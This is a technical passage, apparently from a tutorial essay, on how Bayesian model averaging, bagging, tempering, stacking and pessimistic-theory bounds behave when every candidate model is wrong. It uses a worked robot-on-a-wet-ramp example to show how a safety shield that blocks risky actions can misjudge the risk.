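With equal priors, the odds in favour of Model A are e^14.03 to one, which leaves Model B with less than one millionth of the posterior probability. The averaged risk of a fall on the wet ramp is 0.0100, but the true risk is 0.5, which is exactly Model B's estimate.

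A fall counts heavily against Model A, by 3.9, but about 45 ordinary dry trips offset it, and the robot falls only once in 200 trips. Because delays are common, they determine which model has the higher posterior probability. Model A keeps its lead as long as fewer than about 5% of trips are wet. A shield based on the most pessimistic model above some minimum posterior weight would not help for long either.

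More data of the same kind make the error worse. Jewson (2026) notes in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, while the effect of a wrong model generally does not. A long record also slows recovery. If the customer moves the robot to the site where 10% of trips are wet, Model B starts to gain about 0.083 per trip. After 200 trips at the old site, the averaged risk rises above 0.05 only after about 140 trips and seven falls at the new one. After 1,000 trips at the old site, this takes about 816 trips and 41 falls.

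### A fair coin and two biased models

On the ramp, one model is clearly nearer to the truth. When the models are about equally wrong, the weights become erratic. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, demonstrated this with a fair coin and two models, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and the other with 0.6. Although these models are equally wrong, their posterior probabilities don't reliably stay near one half.

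If x of n tosses are heads, the odds in favour of the 0.4 model are (0.4/0.6)^(2x − n), which depend only on the excess of heads over tails. The posterior stays between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of heads is within five of n/2. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from 500 by about 16, and this deviation grows with the square root of n. Getting 520 heads is therefore unremarkable, but it gives odds of about 11 million to one in favour of the 0.6 model.

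| Tosses | Datasets with a posterior between 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.76% |
| 100,000 | 2.77% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.88% |

In the limit, half of all datasets give complete certainty in one model and half give it in the other.

Yang and Zhu also compared two unequally wrong models, 0.42 and 0.6. The 0.42 model is less wrong and eventually receives nearly all the posterior probability. But at 1,000 tosses, the worse model has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. For every n from 36 to 11,611, this happens in more than 1% of datasets. Yang and Zhu write that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem requires models that err in opposite directions. When they compared 0.40 with 0.42, which err in the same direction, the better model dominated.

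The same thing can happen on the ledge. If its true slip rate were about 5%, the 2% and 10% models would be almost equally wrong. Given separate long records from that ledge, one engineer could become nearly certain that creeping is safe enough, and another nearly certain that it is not.

Yang and Zhu sort the possibilities into three types, which they call good, bad and ugly. In the good type, the models are identical or overlap at their best fit, and the posterior settles on a sensible value between 0 and 1. In the bad type, the models differ but make the same predictions once fitted, and the posterior varies randomly from one dataset to the next. For example, two models of an accurate weighing scale might assume an unknown bias, positive in one and negative in the other. This is fairly harmless, since both estimates of the bias shrink to zero. In the ugly type, which includes the coin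 example, the models are equally wrong and their predictions remain distinct. Giving the models free parameters does not remove the problem.

Yang and Zhu studied this problem because biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA routinely obtain posterior probabilities near 100%, sometimes for trees that contradict one another. They simulated DNA from a known tree with one very short branch and analysed it with a slightly wrong model of how sequences change. With 10,000 sites per sequence, wrong trees received more than 99% support in 16.6% of datasets. They mention the possible reply that this is user error, because the user left the true model off the list. That reply fairly defends Bayes' rule, but it doesn't help someone who cannot write the true model down.

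### When model probabilities are overconfident

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same instability in published research. A well-known study of the US economy had compared nine versions of a model and given one of them a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, in blocks to preserve the order of events, and recalculated the probabilities. Some version scored above 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but which version did so varied among five of the nine. In a brain-imaging study of 25 people, the published analysis found conclusive support for sound entering a network through one particular region, but a noticeable share of the resamples gave conclusive support to another.

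In linear regression, the log of the posterior odds between two models varies most from sample to sample when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the other is not, and when both assume less noise than there is. How far the models are from the truth has no direct effect on this variation, although very wrong models have more room to differ from each other.

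This advice conflicts with what a shield designer would naturally do. With room for only a few models, she would pick contrasting ones, perhaps an optimistic and a pessimistic model of the ramp, to cover the range of possibilities. Oelrich and colleagues specifically warn that using a small set of models at the extremes of the model space is likely to produce overconfident probabilities.

### A posterior that moves towards worse models

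Even convergence to the nearest model is not guaranteed. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed a simple regression problem in which the posterior moves away from the nearest model for a long time. The task is to predict a number from up to 50 input variables, of which only four matter. Each candidate model assumes that the noise level is the same for all data points. In the simulated data, a coin toss determines whether each point is noisy or "easy", and at easy points all the inputs and the output are exactly zero.

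One model in the list has the right four variables and the right average noise. It is the closest to the true distribution in KL divergence and predicts best by squared error. Even though the easy points lie exactly on the line this model predicts, the posterior shifts to models with more and more irrelevant variables as data accumulate, and the predictions get worse. The posterior recovers only at very large sample sizes, and it needs more data with 100 input variables than with 50. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise level the same at every point, as the models assume, standard Bayes performed very well.

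An average over many complicated models can predict little noise at the easy points and more elsewhere, which no single model on the list can do. It therefore gets a better log score than the best single model, so Bayes' rule favours it even though its squared errors are larger. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. Their evidence comes from simulations rather than a proof, but it is enough to rule out the assumption that a large record must have brought the posterior close to the nearest model.

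### Slower learning

Their remedy is a learning rate, an exponent η on the likelihood:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the posterior stays equal to the prior. Values in between give each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does.

The SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order. Before each one, it computes the posterior from the earlier observations, then calculates the expected log score of predicting with a single model drawn at random from that posterior. It picks the η with the best total score. Ordinary BMA would score the averaged prediction instead, so a mixture of bad models can score well if their average predicts well. In the regression problem, SafeBayes chose values of η well below 1 and soon found the right four variables. When the models were correct,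 it did only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

SafeBayes also has a theorem guaranteeing that the posterior, averaged over the successive stages of learning, concentrates on the model nearest in KL divergence. The theorem requires that the models' probabilities for any outcome differ by at most a fixed factor and that the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the best model. On the ramp, the nearest model is Model A, the dangerous one, so the shield fails even though SafeBayes restores convergence to the nearest model. SafeBayes would normally leave the learning rate η at or near 1 there, because it lowers η only when the posterior fails to concentrate.

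If the engineer sets the learning rate η to 0.1 by hand, Model B still has a weight of about 0.20 after the 200 trips, and the averaged risk is 0.11 instead of 0.01. But this only makes the process ten times slower, and after 2,000 trips Model B's weight is again one millionth. Mildner's theorem covers even a learning rate that shrinks as data arrive. The posterior still concentrates on the same hypotheses as long as the learning rate multiplied by the number of observations grows faster than the logarithm of the number of observations.

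Recent work gives little hope of a universal rule for choosing the learning rate η. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) lists five families of methods, including SafeBayes. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin in which no method handled severe misspecification in every case. Another proposal was to pick the η whose fitted model generates data that resemble the real data, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check cannot distinguish between values of η in the standard Gaussian linear model. Setting η below 1 widens the error bars on a model's parameters, which are often too narrow when the model is wrong. However, Jewson notes that a single η cannot in general correct the error bars of all parameters at once.

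### Bagged posteriors

Huggins and Miller address the instability that Yang and Zhu described. Their method, BayesBag, draws a new dataset at random from the observed one, with repetition allowed, and computes the posterior as if that were the real data. It does this about 100 times and averages the resulting posteriors. This takes about 100 times as much computation, but the repetitions are easy to run in parallel.

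For two equally wrong models, the ordinary posterior probability of each tends to 0 or 1 at random. If the resampled datasets are as large as the original, the bagged posterior probability is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. If they are suitably smaller, it tends to one half, which is what most people would want for the coin. Bagging also helps when one model is better. In an example where the better model's expected lead is twice its standard deviation, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favours the worse model in about 1 experiment in 50. The bagged posterior gives the worse model more than 90% probability in fewer than 7 experiments in 100,000.

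The ramp after 200 trips is very close to that example, since Model A's expected lead is 14.0 with a standard deviation of about 7.2. Model B comes out ahead by chance in about 3% of such records. Judged by KL divergence, Model B's lead in those records is an error that bagging should prevent, but on the ramp that lead would keep the robot safe.

Bagging leaves Model B with more weight in the average record. With resamples of 200 trips, Model B has about 3% of the weight, and the averaged risk is a little under 0.03. Huggins and Miller suggest smaller resamples, of n^0.75 observations, when serious misspecification is likely and data are plentiful. Here that means 53 trips, which gives Model B about 18% of the weight and an averaged risk of about 0.10. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 would then block the wet ramp. Relying on this would be unwise, though, because the weight still goes to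 Model A as the record grows. With 2,000 trips and resamples of 2,000, Model B has far less than one millionth of the weight. The theory also assumes independent observations, and Huggins and Miller leave dependent data to future work, so an engineer might resample whole trips rather than single steps.

### Changing what the score measures

Learning rates and bagging both keep the log score of everything the robot observes. Jewson reviews a more radical option, which starts from another way to define the posterior. Among all ways to distribute weight over the models, Bayes' rule picks the one that minimises

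expected loss on the data + KL divergence from the prior,

where the loss is minus the log score. Nothing in this definition requires a true model, so a user can replace the log score with a loss that suits her purpose. Statisticians call the result a Gibbs posterior.

If the engineer scores only whether the robot falls on wet trips, the 198 dry trips drop out of the table. Model B then leads by 3.91 − 0.68 = 3.23, which gives odds of 25 to one in its favour and an averaged risk of 0.48. The weights now reflect how well each model predicts falls on wet trips, which is what the shield needs, but they depend on only two trips. About 13% of 200-trip records contain no wet trips and would leave the weights at their priors, and a record with a single safe wet trip would favour Model A by two to one. Jewson also warns that the uncertainty produced by a different loss is not guaranteed to be meaningful,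 because multiplying the loss by a constant changes how fast the weights move.

A newer method, the predictively oriented posterior, weights models by how well their combined predictions match the data. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) illustrates it with models that are all bell curves of the same width. An ordinary posterior ends up predicting a single such curve, whatever the shape of the data, while the predictively oriented posterior stays spread over several curves if together they match the data better. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the difference between the two posteriors to detect a wrong model. In a seismic example, they almost coincided when the model had the sensors in the right places and differed substantially when it did not. This test is useful for finding out whether a model is wrong,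 which the engineer on the ramp already knows about hers.

### Averaging against picking one model

Despite these faults, BMA often predicts better than the usual alternative of selecting one model and ignoring the rest. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* argues that selection nearly always understates the uncertainty. It gives the example of a study of capital punishment in the United States that compared 20 reasonable models. Their estimates of the net number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9, a disagreement that reporting any one model alone would have hidden.

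The survey also quotes the statistician Edward George, who argued in 1999 that averaging is well suited to cases where every model is wrong, because a mixture can approximate processes that no single model can. A mixture of models that predict risks of 0.01 and 0.5 can match any risk between them, but no set of weights can produce the true risk of 0.7 in the harder variant of the ramp.

The argument also holds only if the weights stay spread across the models. Before the first trip, equal priors give an averaged risk of a fall on the wet ramp of 0.255, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 keeps the robot off the ramp, whereas a shield that had selected Model A would not. With BMA, after about 28 dry trips on average, Model A's better forecasts of delays have raised its weight enough to bring the averaged risk below 0.05. The shield then allows the robot onto the wet ramp, although it has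 never been there.

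## Weighting the models by predictive performance

Posterior probability ends up almost entirely on Model A because Bayes' rule compares single models without accounting for how well they predict in combination. An engineer who intends to use a weighted average can instead choose the weights that make the average predict best, a method called stacking. David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 for single-number predictions, and *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* extended it to whole probability distributions.

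### How stacking chooses the weights

For each observation y_i, the engineer fits every model to all the other observations and notes the probability it then gives to y_i. This leave-one-out prediction keeps a flexible model from earning credit for data it has merely memorised. She then looks for weights w_1, …, w_K, none of them negative and adding up to one, that maximise the average log score of the mixture:

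(1/n) Σ_i log( Σ_k w_k · p(y_i | the other observations, M_k) ).

The inner sum is the probability that the mixture gave to observation i. Stacking scores the mixture on each observation, whereas BMA scores each model over the whole record before mixing. Stacking can therefore give substantial weight to each of two models that fail on different observations.

Refitting every model n times is slow. The usual shortcut is to fit each model once and reweight its fitted parameter values to approximate the effect of removing one observation. A diagnostic identifies the observations for which this approximation is poor, and the engineer refits the model without each of those in turn. Models A and B on the ramp have no parameters to fit, so their leave-one-out predictions are the same as their ordinary predictions.

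Pseudo-BMA, which takes less computation than stacking, adds up each model's leave-one-out log scores and makes its weight proportional to the exponential of the total. For models without free parameters this is the same as BMA with equal priors, so Model A again gets the most weight. Pseudo-BMA+ repeats the calculation many times with random weights on the observations and averages the results. It works much like a bagged posterior, and after 200 trips on the ramp it would leave Model B with a few percent of the weight. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* recommends Pseudo-BMA+ only where stacking takes too much computation.

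Using leave-one-out predictions also avoids BMA's sensitivity to the width of vague priors. Suppose a model has a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1, and the analyst gives it a vague prior with a standard deviation of 10. Increasing the standard deviation to 100 barely changes the fitted model's predictions, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about ten.

### What is proved

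Le and Clarke proved that, as data accumulate, a mixture's average leave-one-out score approaches the score the analyst should expect from it on the next observation. So in the limit, the weights that maximise the leave-one-out score also maximise the expected score. The result covers the log score, squared error and absolute error. But Zulj and colleagues point out that the expectation is under the analyst's own predictive distribution, which comes from the candidate models, not under the process that generates the data. Le and Clarke also restrict their theorem to M-complete problems. In M-open problems, as they strictly define them, there is no true distribution under which the scores could converge.

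Zulj and colleagues proved that, under the true process, the loss from the estimated weights divided by the loss from the best possible weights, chosen with full knowledge of the truth, tends to one. This is called an oracle property. Their proof covers the squared error of average predictions from linear regression models with normal priors. For logistic models, which predict yes-or-no events such as falls, they rely on an assumption about how fast the fitted parameters converge, which nobody has yet proved for wrong Bayesian models with this kind of data. In their simulations of linear models, 1,000 variables influenced the outcome and the models used only 14. Stacking did at least as well as the single model with the best cross-validation score, and gained most when the data were few and noisy.

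A third guarantee does not assume a true process. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, showed that stacking on a stream of data is the same problem as managing a portfolio of shares. Each model is a share whose price is multiplied by the probability the model gave to the latest observation. An investor who divides her money once and never trades ends up with holdings in proportion to the posterior probabilities, which is BMA, while restoring the same proportions every day gives a fixed mixture. Some trading rules have an average shortfall against the best fixed proportions, chosen in hindsight, that shrinks to zero for every possible sequence of prices, whether or not a true model exists. This result requires every model to give a non-zero probability to whatever happens, and some of the faster algorithms need a lower limit on that probability.

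All three results compare the average score of stacking with that of the best fixed mixture of the same models. They do not bound how far that mixture is from the truth or address its forecast in a particular situation, such as a wet ramp.

### Eight wrong bell curves

The standard demonstration, in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, draws data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. BMA converges to the model with mean 3, while stacking converges to a combination of models and gets a better log score at all but the smallest sample sizes.

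In the limit, stacking gives a weight of about 0.62 to the model with mean 3 and 0.38 to the one with mean 4. No set of weights recovers the truth, because a mixture of two such curves is always wider than either. Suppose values above 6 are unsafe. Their true probability is 0.0047. The model BMA chooses gives 0.0013, less than a third of the true value, and the stacked mixture gives 0.0095, about double. The mixture errs on the safe side here only because the list happens to include a model that overestimates this probability.

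When the experimenters added more copies of the model with mean 4, BMA gave that model more weight and predicted worse, but stacking did not change. Duplication matters for anyone who collects simulators, since many of them descend from the same code. If an engineer had nineteen near-copies of Model A and one Model B, equal priors would put the averaged risk on the wet ramp at 0.035 before the first trip, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the trip. With one copy of each model, the averaged risk was 0.255.

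The same paper tests the methods on regression problems with 15 input variables, each with a weak effect on the outcome. In the M-open version, each of 15 models uses a single variable. Stacking gave the best predictions for sample sizes from about 5 to 200. BMA predicted better than selecting a single model at first, but lost this advantage as it converged on one model. In the M-closed version, the models use the first variable, the first two, and so on, so the last model, which uses all 15, is correct. With enough data, nearly every method found the correct model, but BMA failed to because it is sensitive to the priors on the parameters.

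Stacking was unstable in the smallest samples because its weights are based on leave-one-out scores, which were unreliable when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

### Models written by a language model

A designer who lacks good candidate models can now have a language model write them. In Large Language Bayes, the language model writes many small statistical programs from a description of the problem, and BMA combines the ones that run. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced BMA with a form of stacking that penalizes weights far from the BMA weights. For each of three natural hazards, they generated 250 programs, fitted the valid ones to expected annual losses in 20 US counties and tested the mixture on 10 other counties.

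| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Held-out log score, BMA | Held-out log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA again collapsed to one model and stacking did not, but stacking's predictions were no better. Bhide and colleagues argue that the spread of weights represents the uncertainty about the models more faithfully, though they acknowledge they have not shown that it matches the true uncertainty. The flood results give a reason to doubt their argument, because the two mixtures have the same score to three decimal places, which is hard to explain unless the two programs make almost the same predictions. The researchers removed duplicates by comparing code, which does not catch two programs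 that express the same model differently. Splitting weight between two such programs does not represent any uncertainty about the models.

A score of −370 is also terrible. Even if it is a total over ten counties, both mixtures must have given some of the actual losses almost no probability. Neither weighting method can predict well when every model on the list rules out what happens.

### One weight for all trips

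A mixture that gives Model B weight w predicts a delay on a dry ramp with probability 0.5 − 0.2w and a fall on a wet ramp with probability 0.01 + 0.49w. The first probability is correct when w is 0, and the second when w is 1. Stacking must use the same w for both, and the best compromise depends on how often the ramp is wet.

| Share of trips that are wet | Weight on Model B in the limit | Stacked risk of a fall on the wet ramp | True risk | Shield with threshold 0.05 |
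|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.5 | blocks |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.088 | 0.5 | blocks |
| 0.1% | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.5 | permits |

This is a clear improvement on BMA, which converges to 0.01 at the two lower frequencies. But the risk to a robot on a wet ramp is the same in all three rows, which differ only in how often it rains. The shield stops blocking when fewer than about one trip in 350 is wet, so in a climate that dry it lets the robot onto the ramp even when it is raining.

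This happens because the stacking formula averages over all trips. When 1% of trips are wet, there are 99 dry trips for each wet one, and any weight on Model B makes the forecast worse on dry trips. The log score also depends on the ratio by which a predicted probability changes. Raising the predicted risk from 0.01 to 0.088 multiplies it by nearly nine and achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement on wet trips. Raising it from there to 0.5 multiplies it by less than six, while the loss on dry trips grows with the square of the weight. Stacking does well on the average score, since its forecast has a KL divergence from the truth of 0.008, half of Model A's 0.016.

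The choice of score also affects the shield's decision. With squared error, the score for which Zulj and colleagues proved their oracle property, Model B gets a weight of 0.057 when 1% of trips are wet. The stacked risk is then 0.038, so the shield permits the wet ramp. With the other score, the shield blocks it, even though both scores are reasonable and each set of weights is optimal for its score.

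In small samples, the shield's decision about a wet ramp can depend on irrelevant events, such as delays on a dry one. If a record of 200 dry trips contains 100 delays, stacking gives Model B no weight, the risk on the wet ramp is 0.01, and the shield allows the ramp. If the record contains 94 delays, stacking gives Model B a weight of 0.15, which raises the risk to 0.084, and the shield blocks the ramp.

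### Weights that depend on the situation

The natural remedy is to let the weights differ between wet and dry trips, as Yao, Pirš and colleagues do in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021). The paper also explains that when the models differ sharply, a model's ordinary stacking weight is roughly the share of cases in which it gives the best prediction, and how much better that prediction is hardly matters. In the paper's example, one model gives the higher probability to 75% of the data, and its weight is 0.755. Making the other model twice as good on the remaining 25% leaves the weight almost unchanged.

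This is undesirable for a shield, because a model that specializes in rare dangers gets a low weight to match their rarity. Model B's weight is as high as 0.16 because it is only slightly worse than Model A on dry trips. If it were far worse there, its weight would be at most about 0.01, and the stacked risk would be at most about 0.015.

Using separate weights for dry and wet trips removes the conflict on the ramp. In the limit, Model A gets all the weight on dry trips and Model B gets all the weight on wet ones, and the combination gives exactly the true probabilities. It stays correct when the customer moves the robot to a rainier site, because the weights no longer depend on how often the ramp is wet. Ordinary stacking would need a correction for the change in weather, and that correction is noisy when wet trips are rare in the old record.

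Stacking the wet trips on their own leaves the engineer with little data, because a typical 200-trip record contains only two. About 23% of 200-trip records contain at least one wet trip but no fall, and stacking then gives Model A all the weight on wet trips. Hierarchical stacking reduces this noise by partial pooling. It assumes that the log-odds of the models' weights in different situations scatter around a shared mean, and it estimates both the mean and the scatter from the data. Pooling barely changes the weights for situations with plenty of data, but moves those for rarely seen situations towards the shared mean.

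Yao and colleagues tested hierarchical stacking on a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh, in which researchers asked people with arsenic in their wells whether they would switch to a neighbour's. Five models predicted the answers. Hierarchical stacking had the best average log score and the smallest gap between predicted and actual frequencies. It also did best on the 10 to 200 households that each method predicted worst, which is encouraging for safety. Fully separate weights came out close to 0 or 1 and had the largest such gap. They were especially unreliable for the 7% of households whose head had at least a high-school education.

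In their second test, on polls from the 2016 US presidential election, hierarchical stacking used weights that varied by state. It beat ordinary stacking in states with many polls but only matched it in states with few. This result is less encouraging for the wet ramp, which resembles a state with few polls.

Partial pooling can also move the weights in the wrong direction. On the ramp, the shared mean would come mostly from dry trips, so after one or two wet trips pooling would move the wet weights towards Model A. Pooling improves average accuracy when situations resemble one another, but wet and dry trips here do not. The weights have an ordinary Bayesian prior, so the engineer can use her own judgement to set it and start the wet trips with most of the weight on Model B. The shield then blocks until a fair number of safe wet trips have shifted enough weight to Model A. This seems the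 right default, although the safety of the first wet trips then depends on her judgement and not on stacking.

The weights can vary only with features that the robot observes. If rain and detergent look the same to its sensors, they share one set of weights. The method is otherwise flexible. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) lets the weights vary smoothly with a star's measured properties. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) lets them depend on the outcome itself, so that one model can count for more in forecasts of extreme values. Its main theorem, which does refer to the true process, is that the weights converge to those with the best long-run log score, which is still an average over all outcomes.

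Simulating data from the stacked mixture and comparing them with the real data within subgroups can reveal that a stacked forecast is wrong in a particular situation. Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, do this for the reading scores of girls and boys. Suppose ten wet trips on the ramp have produced five falls. If the stacked risk of 0.088 were right, five or more falls would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such sets of ten trips. Comparing the fall rate across wet and dry trips together would take much longer to reveal the error.

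### Scores aimed at the unsafe event

The engineer can also keep a single set of weights and change the score. Scoring the models only on the trips that ended in a fall rewards exaggeration, because a model that always predicts a fall would get a perfect score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) is named after this problem and reviews scores that avoid it. These scores are proper, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

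One of them is the censored likelihood score. As *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) explains, it combines a yes-or-no log score for whether the outcome crossed a threshold with an ordinary log score for outcomes beyond it, so everything on the harmless side counts as a single outcome. On the ramp, the engineer would score each trip as a fall or no fall and ignore delays. Dry trips then no longer affect the weights, as with the Gibbs posterior that scored only falls, and stacking puts all the weight on Model B in the limit, however rare the wet trips are.

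One argument against discarding the delays assumes that one of the two models is true. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) recounts the argument that if one of two candidate distributions is the true one, the most powerful test between them uses the ordinary log score, so a score that ignores part of the data wastes evidence. When both models are false, Model A's accuracy about delays is not evidence that it is accurate about falls, because neither model has to be right about both.

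*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) finds a trade-off between accuracy on common outcomes and on high-impact ones, and balances the two by training forecasts on the ordinary score plus γ times the weighted score. On the ramp with 0.1% wet trips, γ = 2 gives a stacked risk of 0.051, just enough to block, and γ = 99 gives 0.23. The shield's decision depends on γ, and no value is obviously right. Since a shield needs only the probability of the unsafe event, it is simpler to use the event-focused score alone for the shield's weights and choose separate weights for anything else the robot predicts.

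World models often produce simulated futures instead of formulas. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) describes free software for the statistics language R that computes such scores from simulated samples, but rare events require a great many samples. If none of a model's simulations contains a fall and the engineer records the probability of a fall as zero, the first real fall gives that model a log score of minus infinity.

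### Data that arrive in order

Leave-one-out prediction assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. If a robot records its position ten times a second, a model fitted to the readings just before and after a missing one can fill it in easily. The score then measures how well the model interpolates, but a shield needs the model to forecast.

The remedy is leave-future-out validation, which scores each observation with a model fitted only to earlier data. Yao and colleagues used it for the election polls, predicting one week ahead and choosing the weights from only the last four weeks because opinion shifts. The engineer should likewise score forecasts over the period the shield covers. For a shield that checks safety 20 steps ahead, she should score each model's probability of an unsafe event within 20 steps, not only its one-step forecasts.

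A short window helps the weights adapt to a changing environment but discards rare events. On the ramp, 37% of 200-trip windows contain no fall. The online methods of Waxman and colleagues use each observation once, in order, so they account for time without a fixed window. In their experiments, which included neural networks and models of financial volatility, online stacking outperformed online BMA in every case. They also note that in online BMA a model's weight can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, after which no further evidence can restore it. None of these methods can learn about trips that the robot never makes, so if a shield blocks the wet ramp, they get no more data from wet trips.

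### When every model is too optimistic

In the harder variant of the ramp, no mixture can reach the true risk of 0.7. With separate weights for wet trips, or with a score aimed at falls, the weight on Model B rises to 1, but the stacked risk gets no higher than 0.5, even with more data.

A shield with a threshold of 0.05 still blocks the action, since even 0.5 is far above that. But if the two models' risk estimates are 0.01 and 0.04 and the true risk is 0.07, every mixture of the estimates is below 0.05, so the shield permits the action whatever the weights.

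*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* answers that if the list of models is long enough, some mixture of them should be close to the truth. That may be reasonable for prediction in general, but a shield needs at least one model on the list to be pessimistic enough in the situation at hand. Adding more models does not help if they are all too optimistic.

Le and Clarke instead drop the requirement that the weights be positive and add up to one. In their example, two regression models each use one of two unrelated inputs. If the weights must add up to one, each model gets a weight of one half, and the combined prediction is half the size it should be. Without that requirement, each gets a weight of one and the prediction is right. On the wet ramp, weights of 1.41 on Model B and −0.41 on Model A would give the true risk of 0.7.

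For probabilities, however, such weights can give impossible values. If the two models gave risks of 0.3 and 0.9 on another ramp, the same weights would put the risk there at 1.14. On the original ramp, the weights add no information, because the engineer can find them only by counting how often the robot falls when the ramp is wet, and that count already gives the risk.

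## Blocking whatever the most pessimistic plausible model forbids

An averaged risk always lies between the lowest and highest estimates on the list, and on the ramp the weights usually put it closer to the lowest. A shield can instead set aside the models that the data have made implausible, take the highest risk that any remaining model predicts, and block the action if that risk is over the threshold. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proved that such a rule bounds the true risk if the true process is on the list. Their paper, which appeared at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, calls the candidate models theories and the unsafe event harm.

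The problem has been compared to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority. The highest estimate of the danger cannot be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's. In practice, some theories are much less plausible than others, and a list long enough to include the true theory will also include some absurdly alarming ones. The shield therefore needs a rule that excludes implausible theories but is very unlikely to exclude the true one.

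### Independent observations

If the observations are independent, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to one, so it eventually stays above every other theory's. For each proposed action, the shield multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm probability that theory predicts, picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, this estimate is at least the true harm probability, because the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's and its posterior is no larger.

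The theorem does not give the number of observations after which this holds. It also does not apply to most robots, because their observations depend on their earlier actions.

### A floor under the true theory

The general result needs no independence. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by p(z)/m(z), where p(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z and m(z) is the posterior-weighted average of the probabilities from all the theories. Write W for one divided by the true theory's posterior. The observation multiplies W by m(z)/p(z). Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the expected next value of W is

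Σ p(z) · W · m(z)/p(z) = W · Σ m(z) ≤ W.

The true probabilities cancel, and the averaged ones sum to at most one. A quantity like W, whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, is called a supermartingale.

To check this on the ledge, suppose the 2% model is true and both models start with a posterior of one half, so W is 2. A slip cuts the true model's posterior to 1/6 and raises W to 6. A step without a slip raises the posterior to about 0.521 and lowers W to about 1.918. The expected value of W after the step is 0.02 × 6 + 0.98 × 1.918, which is 2 again.

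By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding £20. If the chance were higher, stopping at £20 would make a profit on average.

Setting k to 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The designer can therefore choose a cutoff α slightly below δ times that prior and keep every theory whose posterior is at least α. (Bengio and colleagues compare each theory's posterior with the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones, which sometimes keeps a few more theories.) The retained set is always finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the true theory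 at every step. Whenever it contains the true theory, the highest harm probability assigned by any theory in the set is at least the true harm probability.

### Ten theories

Suppose ten theories each start with a prior of 0.1 and the designer chooses δ = 0.05. The cutoff is then just below 0.005. After some data has come in, the shield evaluates an action for which the theories predict the following.

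| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.60 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.004 in total | 0.01 each |

The first five theories pass the cutoff, and the highest risk among them is 0.15, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the action. Bayesian model averaging estimates the risk at 0.017 and permits it. The rule for independent data also permits it, because it selects Theory 1 and estimates a risk of 0.01.

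If the designer sets δ to 0.01 for more confidence, the cutoff falls to just below 0.001, which puts Theory 6 back in the set and raises the bound to 0.60. A larger δ makes the bound less reliable, because it may fail with probability δ. Before the run starts, the chance that the shield permits a harmful action at any given step is at most δ plus the threshold, or 0.10 with the original settings.

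The cutoff also depends on the prior of a theory that the designer cannot identify. If there are ten theories with equal priors, she still knows that this prior is 0.1. With a million equal priors, the cutoff would be 0.00000005, and the shield would have to take into account a great many implausible theories.

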